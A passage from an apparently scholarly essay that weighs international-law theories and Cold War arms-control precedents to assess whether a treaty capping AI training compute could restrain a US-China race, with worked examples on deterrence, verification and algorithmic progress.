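The claim that legal argument drained support for war looks weaker. Legal argument may have postponed an attack for many years, which would be an achievement, but it did not remove the pressure for one. The claim is also hard to test as she states it, because legal argument can be credited with defusing the dispute for a time even if war eventually comes. Only an early war would count against it, and Iraq comes close to that. The United States took its accusations against Iraq to the Security Council in the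 autumn of 2002, inspectors returned that November, and the invasion began the following March. The same institutions were available in both disputes, so something else must explain why one of them stayed peaceful for so much longer.

Hakimi allowed that the Iranian dispute might intensify over time, and the events of June 2025 fit her account of Libya better than her account of Iran. The board's finding came a day before the attack, so it can hardly have caused an operation that must have taken months to prepare, but it gave the attackers something official to cite.

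How the deal ended matters more for the procedural purpose. President Trump complained mainly about its terms, including the expiry dates of some limits, and only secondarily about Iranian compliance. A commission that hears compliance disputes can do little when a party thinks the bargain itself is bad. An American president who concluded that an AI treaty was giving away the country's lead could likewise withdraw, even if every inspection had gone well.

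### Fights that are not arguments

*In Praise of Conflict*, by the international lawyer Daniel Bodansky, argues that Hakimi has shown less than she claims. In his view, she has shown that law sometimes enables conflict and that conflict is sometimes useful, which means that the cooperation thesis is incomplete, but not that it is false. A business contract can lead to a lawsuit, but nobody would say that contracts exist to produce lawsuits. Similarly, he thinks the Montreal Protocol exists to protect the ozone layer, even though it contains some ambiguous terms and permits trade measures against countries that have not joined.

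Bodansky's other objection, to the chess game, is that shared rules are essential to legal conflict but not to conflict in general. Games and lawsuits need them, but the Visigoths sacked Rome without sharing a legal framework with the Romans, and people in a barroom brawl fight without the rules that govern boxing. Even a chess player can abandon the rules and end the game by shooting the opponent.

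In *Professor Hakimi's Reply on The Work of International Law*, Hakimi answers the first objection by saying that she never denied that states use law to cooperate. She disputes the belief that conflict hinders cooperation, which Bodansky expresses when he asks whether law promotes cooperation "or" conflict. The Montreal Protocol promotes both, because it gives its members new things to disagree about. Its drafters may not have intended that, but an agreement can have unintended functions.

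Hakimi does not address the sack of Rome in her reply, but she and Bodansky disagree about it less than the exchange suggests. In her original article she accepted, as he does, that a situation without shared rules could still turn violent, and said only that people would be confused about what was happening. This is the more important of Bodansky's objections for a treaty on AI, because an AI race may be one of the conflicts that need no shared rules.

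Nico Krisch, in *Coexistence, Cooperation, Conflict*, finds Hakimi's diagnosis largely convincing but makes the opposite complaint, that her examples are too benign. International law helped European powers justify taking much of the earth, and he asks whether it also licensed the nuclear arms race between the superpowers. He would describe law as a place where states struggle to entrench their own views, with no purpose of its own. Hakimi agrees that she left out many destructive conflicts, but says she aimed only to rebut the charge that law is ineffective or illegitimate whenever conflict persists.

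Krisch's question about the arms race has some merit. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both countries could fit several warheads to each missile without breaking the agreement, and they did. A ceiling on training would likewise legitimise whatever it left out. If a treaty capped training runs but not inference, two governments could race to build the largest data centres for running finished models, and each could truthfully say that it was complying.

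The political scientist Ian Hurd similarly criticizes scholars who assume that international institutions are forms of cooperation. That assumption makes more institutions always look like progress, and makes it easy to overlook that an institution can have losers. For example, if India joined the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, it would have to accept a ceiling on training while only the United States and China had a vote. Those two countries might cooperate closely in running the treaty, but an Indian official could reasonably call it an imposition.

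### Authority without a sovereign

Hakimi (2026) extends the argument to the idea of law itself in a later article, *Thinking Constructively About International Law*. She thinks most international lawyers still hold a "sovereigntist" theory of law. Only an imaginary sovereign with absolute authority and a monopoly on force could meet that theory's conditions for law to exist, be effective and be justifiable. The cooperation thesis looks like a special case of this theory, because such a sovereign could order the parties to stop arguing.

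She argues instead that authority grows out of practice, as people invoke the law and others accept or reject what they say. In a reply to critics, Verfassungsblog's *Thinking Constructively Together* (2026), she separates authority from coercion, which can destroy an old order without creating another, and applies the distinction to a war then under way in the Middle East. She writes that President Trump had enormous military and economic power but couldn't turn it into the authority he needed to build a new order there.

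The law professor Veronika Bílková raises two doubts about Hakimi's argument in Verfassungsblog's *International Law Beyond Sovereignty* (2026). Hakimi admits that few lawyers today believe in a single sovereign, so the theory she attacks may have few adherents. And if authority emerges from scattered practices, it is harder to say which obligations are legal and who owes them to whom.

Bílková's second doubt is serious for an AI treaty. In the SS-19 dispute, the doctrine that states are bound only by what they have accepted made it clear that the American definition of a heavy missile did not bind the Soviet Union. Washington disliked this conclusion, but it prevented a worse argument over whether Soviet silence had amounted to consent. Governments that want to dispute compliance in shared terms need to know which terms are binding, and the old-fashioned test of signature and consent is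 a good way to establish that.

Gemma Lligadas González is more optimistic in *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She argues that international law will survive because rivals need to compete over what it means. The United States has turned against many international institutions, while its main rivals have presented themselves as defenders of a version of international law that stresses sovereignty and consent. In *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order* (2025), Hakimi and Cogan also expect the content of the law to change, because it developed alongside American power and depended on it.

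If that is right, China has a reason to help write the vocabulary of an AI treaty even if it has no wish to slow down. Cai Cuihong's warning that China would reject compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone is consistent with this. But a government may want to shape the terms without wanting to settle them. Two governments competing to define "training run" may each prefer having no definition to accepting the other's.

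### Compliance as a problem to manage

Not all lawyers who accept the cooperation thesis think that treaties need penalties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, any more than realists can prove that states keep their word only when it suits them. They adopt the assumption because it directs attention to what officials do to improve compliance.

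It is plausible that states tend to comply with the treaties they sign. Following an existing rule saves a government from repeatedly recalculating its interests. States also negotiate treaties at length and don't have to sign them, so the result will usually suit them to some degree. And officials feel some obligation to obey the law, as other people do.

If this is right, most breaches are not caused by a decision to cheat. Chayes and Chayes give three other causes: the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the promised changes take time. They consider almost all the violations the United States alleged against the Soviet Union open to honest dispute; the exception is the Krasnoyarsk radar. A treaty should therefore aim for an overall level of compliance that is acceptable given the interests at stake, rather than perfect compliance.

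Ambiguity can still do damage if nobody challenges it. Before Krasnoyarsk, the Soviets had built radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still on the edge of the country, as the ABM Treaty required. The United States didn't react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build the next one further inland. An early complaint might have been awkward, but it would have shown how far inland the United States was willing to accept a radar.

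The point about capacity applies strongly to AI, because companies carry out most frontier training. A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere covers only what governments do, so any government can comply by not testing. A treaty on sulphur dioxide is harder to carry out, because a government has to pass laws, hire inspectors and change the behaviour of power companies and drivers. A limit on frontier training would be more like the sulphur dioxide treaty. Some breaches would be failures of regulation, and the dispute procedure would need a way to distinguish these from breaches that the government had ordered or tolerated.

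Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but dispute the explanation. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, when her district's orchestras have actually switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign. If they mostly sign treaties that require little of them, they will mostly comply, whether or not anyone enforces the rules.

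The missing variable is depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and punish cheating by suspending the agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts get deeper.

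The logic is easy to reproduce. They discount each period by 5%, so that a loss in the next period counts for 0.95 of a loss now. If a country can cheat for one period before the treaty collapses, a permanent collapse costs it

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19

times the treaty's value in a single period. A gain from cheating worth 1.5 times that value needs two periods of punishment to deter it, a gain worth ten times needs fifteen, and no suspension can deter a gain worth more than nineteen. A secret AI project that produced a decisive lead might well be worth more than that to a government, and its rival might no longer be able to punish it.

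By this measure, a duty to declare training runs is shallow, and good management may be enough to sustain it. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be among the deepest commitments in any arms-control treaty. Downs and colleagues quote a partial reply from the Chayeses, who argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit. For AI, this holds only if the rival can act on the discovery in time.

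### One record, several verdicts

Suppose that a treaty with a ceiling on training has been in force for five years. Inspectors have found no run above the limit. The two governments have made 40 complaints against each other and settled 28 of them, and the other 12 are still open. The positions in this debate would lead people to judge that record by different questions:

| Position | What to ask about the record |
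|---|---|
| Cooperation thesis, weak variant | Why are 12 disputes still open, and could any of them lead to an attack? |
| Cooperation thesis, strong variant | Has the race slowed, and how far have the disputes got in the way? |
| Hakimi | What would the governments have done if they had had no way to complain? |
| Bodansky | Has the treaty achieved what the parties signed it for? |
| Krisch | Who has paid for the rules, and what have the rules made respectable? |
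| Chayes and Chayes | Is compliance good enough for both sides to feel safe? |
| Downs and colleagues | Has the ceiling made anyone train less than they wanted to? |

The last question could overturn a favourable verdict. If no developer wanted to exceed the ceiling, five years without a breach would be almost no evidence of whether the treaty could restrain one that did. Supporters of the strong variant of the thesis should worry about this most, because the restraint purpose is close to that variant.

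Hakimi's question suits the procedural purpose best, but it is the hardest to answer because it is about something that didn't happen. Supporters of procedure need a test that their treaty could fail. They could check whether governments wait for an answer before responding to an alarm, and whether accusations become more specific as evidence comes in. If a complaint begins as "they are cheating" and ends as a disagreement over whether utilisation was 15% or 40%, the parties have made progress even if the dispute remains unresolved. If a government resumes training on the day of the alarm and treats the procedure as mere show, the treaty has failed by the procedural standard too.

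### Whether shared language can reach a race

Two governments could race without disagreeing. They could agree on how many chips each has, how fast each is moving and how dangerous the result may be, and still race, with neither accusing the other of anything. In that respect, a race is more like Bodansky's brawl than like chess.

A treaty obligation changes how a state responds to another state's weapons. Chayes and Chayes consider what would have happened if the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence without the ABM Treaty. The United States would have seen a military problem and responded with a system of its own or some other measure. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked a broadly hostile reaction and damaged relations for a long time. The radars and interceptors would have been identical, but under the treaty, building them would have been a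 broken promise that the two governments could argue about, rather than a move in an arms race.

Whether the argument could then slow the race depends on why the governments are racing. If they race out of fear, each acts on a belief about the other, and evidence can change a belief. Take the version of the trust dilemma in which a state should hold back only if it is more than 95% sure that its rival will too. After an unexplained alarm, it is 90% sure, so it is about to race. It asks for records. A compliant rival could produce records that match its account 90% of the time, and a cheat could do so 20% of the time. If the records match, the chance that the rival is holding back becomes

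(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 98%

and the state has reason to stay with the treaty. But if a cheat could forge matching records 80% of the time, the same answer would raise the figure only to 91%, and the state would still race. The shared vocabulary lets it ask the right question, but the answer helps only if a cheat would struggle to give it.

If governments are racing for an advantage in frontier AI, as in a prisoner's dilemma, shared terms can help only by identifying the breach that triggers a penalty. The penalty itself has to deter governments from committing that breach.

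A deeper difficulty arises if the two countries want different things from AI. Hakimi discusses Timothy Meyer's suggestion that international law may be worst at handling conflicts of values, and that appeals to technical expertise can make them worse. She isn't sure he is right about how the law works now, but she agrees that it needs to accommodate such conflicts more readily. A treaty with limits set in FLOP would be highly technical. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that the United States and China are racing to shape the world order, their officials could settle every dispute about utilisation and synthetic data without discussing what kind of order each country wants.

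## Where the comparison with arms control fails

The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted different kinds of world order, and they still agreed to limit their missiles. Supporters of a treaty on AI training often take encouragement from this. As an argument, the comparison runs:

1. Arms control limited dangerous technology between rivals.
2. Frontier AI resembles that technology in the ways that matter.
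3. So similar treaties can limit frontier AI.

The first premise is true of some weapons at some times. Whether the second is true depends on which features of the older technologies made treaties possible.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists conditions for limiting a weapon, drawn from cases that go back to the papal bans on the crossbow. Governments have to want a limit, and whether they do depends on how they weigh the weapon's military value against its horrors and the instability it causes. The limit also has to be feasible. That requires a clear rule and states that can obey it and check on each other, and it is easier when few states' consent is essential.

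A weapon's military value usually matters more to states than the suffering it would cause. Nuclear weapons would cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. This is discouraging for a treaty on AI training, since both governments see frontier AI as a source of power. The Soviet-American treaties did limit a highly valued weapon, but SALT I froze launchers at roughly the existing level and left each side with a formidable force. The MIRI draft would require a much larger sacrifice, because its ceiling is below what developers have already trained.

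Total bans have held up better in wartime than rules with exceptions, but the superpowers managed very complicated rules because only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. An American-Chinese treaty on training would have both advantages, though it would still be vulnerable to accidents. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain refrained from bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. A training run that exceeded a ceiling by mistake could end restraint in a similar way, which is a good reason to have a procedure for explaining mistakes.

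### Objects to count

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that nuclear weapons are physical and need a lot of infrastructure, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. This is true of finished models but only partly true of frontier training, which uses thousands of chips in a large building. Lamberth and Scharre add that a limit on computation can still work if a few chips are smuggled, because a large training run needs many more.

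A country can cut up a missile where satellites can see it, but once it has trained a model, it can't show that it has kept no copy. Copies can also spread without the developer's permission. In 2023 LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released only to selected users, leaked onto the internet forum 4chan. An AI treaty therefore has to prevent dangerous training runs rather than reduce an existing stock, as a missile treaty can. This weakens the restraint purpose more than the procedural purpose, since the two governments can still argue about chips and declared runs.

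Dodge and Hochberg take the objection further, calling it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never meant to handle. According to a note to their article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this criticism, based on a conversation with one author. They direct the criticism at the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025, although, as they describe the plans, neither proposed to count or cap anything.

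The draft treaties cap computation, which is one of the inputs on Dodge and Hochberg's list. The charge would be a good one against a treaty that treated AI models as warheads. Arms control has dealt with inputs before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states produce enriched uranium and plutonium, which can fuel either a power station or a bomb, provided that international inspectors can check how states use them. The rest of the charge is that nobody can inspect the inputs to AI, which may be true of talent but is too pessimistic about chips.

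The warning about Atoms for Peace is more troubling. President Eisenhower proposed the programme in 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use, and some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programmes. Plan A, under which frontier companies would publish their algorithms, runs a similar risk if the deal collapses. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this risk by restricting the research.

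### Civilian and military uses

Almost every weapon has a related civilian technology, so dual use alone can't explain why some treaties succeed and others fail. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the two uses look physically different, whether they have to be developed and deployed differently, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

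Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector will learn about things the treaty doesn't cover, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

Combining the two variables gives four cases:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a range of verification methods | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
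| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970: talks but no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", because states there need intrusive inspections and can't afford to allow them.

A technology can move between these cases. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet missile and space programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch sites, so American intelligence could tell them apart and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

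Peaceful spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove that it was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but they are extrapolating from a few cases. They examined 24 technologies over 29 periods, only five of which fall in the dead zone. States did agree to a treaty on biological weapons, one of the five cases, though it has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles, another of the five, as strong support for their theory, though states have had little reason to limit them. The data set also leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they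 describe AI as one of these.

Their prediction is also about military AI systems. An inspector might have to read a system's code to tell whether it is military or civilian. A ceiling on training avoids this problem because it prohibits every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Lamberth and Scharre recommend this kind of rule when software is hard to inspect. For example, a government that feared swarms of small AI-guided drones could seek a ban on all small armed drones, because nobody can see from the outside how capable a drone's software is. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads.

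Inspectors of AI training would therefore need to distinguish a prohibited run from the other work that chips do. The building that houses a large cluster is easy to recognise, but the cluster's use can change within hours. Counting its chips is rather like counting warships, but finding out what they computed could expose other users' secrets and is much closer to the dead zone. In War on the Rocks, Daley similarly places training clusters between fixed missiles and biotechnology, where one fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

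A rule that applies to AI development regardless of its intended use also holds back civilian research, which makes restraint harder to accept. Such a rule helps with the procedural purpose of a treaty by giving the parties a clear line to argue about, but the evidence needed to settle an argument is still sensitive.

Governments could make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. The superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and easier verification was a side effect. Vaynman and Volpe return to this idea in a chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They reject an international inspectorate for AI modelled on the nuclear one, because nuclear plants are isolated enough that inspectors learn little about a country's other forces, whereas AI inspectors could learn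 much more. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel, which would require military AI to use distinctive hardware or carry a digital watermark.

The cartel would not limit training, but a treaty that did could use the same principle. For example, limiting the connections between groups of chips would make a training cluster look as different from an ordinary data centre as a missile silo does from a launch pad.

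### Private developers

Governments built and owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but private companies develop most frontier AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this gives industry far more influence over AI safety than it ever had over arms control. The American government also relies on these companies to stay ahead, and strict rules might slow them. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations.

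A treaty is possible even when private companies own the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention subjects chemical companies, which supply much of the world economy, to intrusive inspections. Those companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, and AI companies would probably do the same.

AI companies have less reason to cooperate than firms that have joined other restrictive regimes. In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe find that firms have joined such regimes to enter lucrative markets or to get government help with the cost of compliance. A ceiling on training offers a frontier developer little of either benefit and may forbid its next product. A government that wanted restraint would have to overcome these companies' opposition before it could make commitments to other countries.

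Private ownership also complicates disputes. An official who receives a complaint may have to ask a company what happened, and the company may have its own reasons to mislead the official. Vaynman and Volpe expect most breakthroughs to stay visible because companies advertise their achievements, but a company would be less likely to advertise one that a treaty had banned.

### Progress under a fixed ceiling

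McNamara notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. AI could change beyond recognition during a much shorter negotiation, and it would keep changing after a treaty was signed.

Lamberth and Scharre find that earlier treaties on new technology often failed because the negotiators guessed wrongly how it would develop. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only if it was released from projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically legal because the gas came from canisters. A compute threshold has the same weakness, because it blocks one route to a dangerous capability and leaves others open.

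The main alternative route is a better algorithm. Suppose a capability takes *C* FLOP of training today, and researchers reduce the requirement by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it takes *C*/*r*ᵗ. A ceiling of *L* therefore excludes the capability only until

*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln *r*

Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The computation needed to reach a given score halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, so *r* was about 2.5. The estimate that Scher and colleagues use is 3. If the dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and the ceiling is 10²⁴, the margin is tenfold, and a developer who obeys the treaty will reach the capability in two to two and a half years:

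| Computation the capability needs today, relative to the ceiling | Years until a legal run reaches it, if *r* is 2.5 | Years, if *r* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 | 6.3 |

A wider margin helps less than one might expect, since each extra factor of ten buys only two or two and a half years.

The parties could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved. If *r* is 3, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to preserve the original margin. But runs that small are difficult to police. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would now need two years to reach the original ceiling. After three years of such progress, they could match the result of a run of that size in about four weeks.

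These rates may not hold under a treaty. The ImageNet figure comes from one task in an earlier period, and researchers who can't run large experiments may discover less. But if Ansari is right that heavy inference can replace 99% of the training for some capabilities, a hundredfold margin could disappear without any new algorithm.

Missile treaties had a milder version of this problem. SALT I allowed each side to put more warheads on each missile, but each had to flight-test its new missiles, and the other could watch the tests. A developer, however, can improve a training algorithm without building anything a satellite could detect.

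Algorithmic progress weakens the restraint purpose more than any other difference between AI and missiles. A fixed ceiling on training computation only delays a dangerous capability, because better algorithms can reach it with less computation. A lasting limit would also have to cover research, which is much harder to verify than computation. The procedural purpose is largely unaffected, as two governments can still settle whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. But the answer will matter less each year unless they also have a procedure for changing the limit.

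### Parity and mutual vulnerability

The superpowers began serious arms control only once neither was far ahead. Fujimoto and Benz write that American nuclear policy in the 1940s and 1950s aimed to preserve the country's lead. By the early 1960s much of that lead was gone, and each side came to accept that neither could win a nuclear war. Daley argues that some of the later agreements rested partly on this acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. If an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly, the two sides may have no comparable reason for restraint.

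Parity may be the easier of the two conditions to meet. In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to stay roughly level, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have produced competitive models despite American export controls. However, a lead of a few months could matter if it let one side disarm the other.

James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that it would be. He argues that even a state with far better AI could not rely on a first strike to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. It could never test such an attack in reality, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect key systems from networks. AI could not provide a perfect defence against a nuclear attack either. A country that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion.

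If Fearon is right, there is less reason to fear the race, but restraint is also less risky. In the trust dilemma where a state got −20 for holding back while its rival raced, the state had to be more than 95% sure that its rival would hold back. If nuclear deterrence raises that payoff to 0 and the other payoffs stay the same, the state need only be more than 50% sure, so much weaker verification would be enough.

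But governments would have to believe him. Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter of the collection that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, regardless of what it can do. A leader who wrongly feared a disarming strike might still race, or attack first.

Some theorists hope to create a new form of mutual vulnerability. Fujimoto and Benz describe one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but that depended on each superpower seeing that the other had missiles able to survive an attack. A government planning sabotage would have to find the right AI project in time and disable every copy of the model.

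The lack of an accepted balance mainly undermines the restraint purpose. Daley's scheme of declared and monitored training runs is less demanding than a ceiling, and the warning it gives is useful to both countries if neither can be sure that a lead would last. But a government that expected a permanent monopoly would not want to warn its rival, so the procedural purpose would fail too.

### Using part of the analogy

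Daley calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Arms-control research is a good source of questions about verification, such as what inspectors must observe, what else they will learn and whether they will detect a violation in time. But it can't show that the United States and China have a common interest in limiting AI. The experience of SALT I can therefore help in designing a consultative commission, even if it gives no reason to expect a ceiling.

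McNamara also wants to use the analogy selectively, but keeps some arms-control strategy. One suggestion is graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a Cold War idea in which one power takes a small cooperative step without waiting for an agreement and urges the others to match it. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first. But the EU is behind in AI, so its restraint would do little to reassure the US or China. The idea would work better if either of them went first, for example by announcing its largest training runs for a year.

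McNamara also hopes that a treaty could stigmatise dangerous AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped to stigmatise the spread of nuclear weapons. But the difficulty of building nuclear weapons also limits their spread. AI is easier to copy, so limiting the spread of dangerous AI would depend more on stigma.

Fujimoto and Benz defend a closer comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that the stakes are similar, that nuclear arms control has the longest record of rivals verifying each other's promises, and that AI researchers already understand the basic ideas of deterrence. The record is a good reason to study the nuclear case, but familiarity is a weaker one, because people can easily apply parts of a familiar example that don't fit.

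Others would give up limits on development altogether. Péczeli (2024) argues in *The Washington Quarterly* that arms control for emerging technologies can manage competition but not limit development. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour when they can't verify limits on a technology. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Responding that late may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but it would be a poor way to deal with a model that nobody could control.

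### The ozone layer and biological weapons

In some respects, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 may be a better comparison for a treaty on AI training than SALT I. The protocol, which Bodansky used as an example of a treaty with a plain purpose, limits the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals were civilian products made by private companies, and production was concentrated enough for governments to control. Members can also tighten the limits on a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty, which would be a useful model for a training ceiling that has to change as algorithms improve.

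No country hoped to dominate the others by making more refrigerants, as one might by building more powerful AI, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. A government that gave up frontier AI might find that smaller models could not replace it.

Cheating also left a trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists analyzing air samples reported that emissions of a banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A secret training run leaves nothing comparable for another country to sample.

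The ozone comparison supports the restraint purpose only for governments that mainly fear that anyone who builds a superintelligence will lose control of it. That danger is shared, as the loss of the ozone layer was, so a government that cheated would endanger itself. If governments mainly fear that a rival will use AI against them, the Montreal Protocol offers little evidence about whether they will hold back.

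Of the comparisons with arms control, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 should worry supporters of a treaty most. It shows that rivals can agree to ban a technology in the dead zone, but the United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, which fits Lamberth and Scharre's finding that states mostly give up weapons they don't greatly value. The convention also failed to stop the secret Soviet programme because it had no inspectors. Daley points out that attempts to add a verification system failed partly for political reasons, including disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

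The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents by their purpose, so an inspector who finds a fermenter must still work out what it is for. A compute threshold avoids that difficulty as long as training a dangerous model takes a building full of chips. Better algorithms will gradually remove this advantage by reducing the number of chips needed. If a few weeks on 16 chips eventually become enough, inspectors will have to look for small installations that, like fermenters, could have a legitimate use. Verification would then have become harder over time, whereas missiles became easier to verify when the superpowers moved them into silos.
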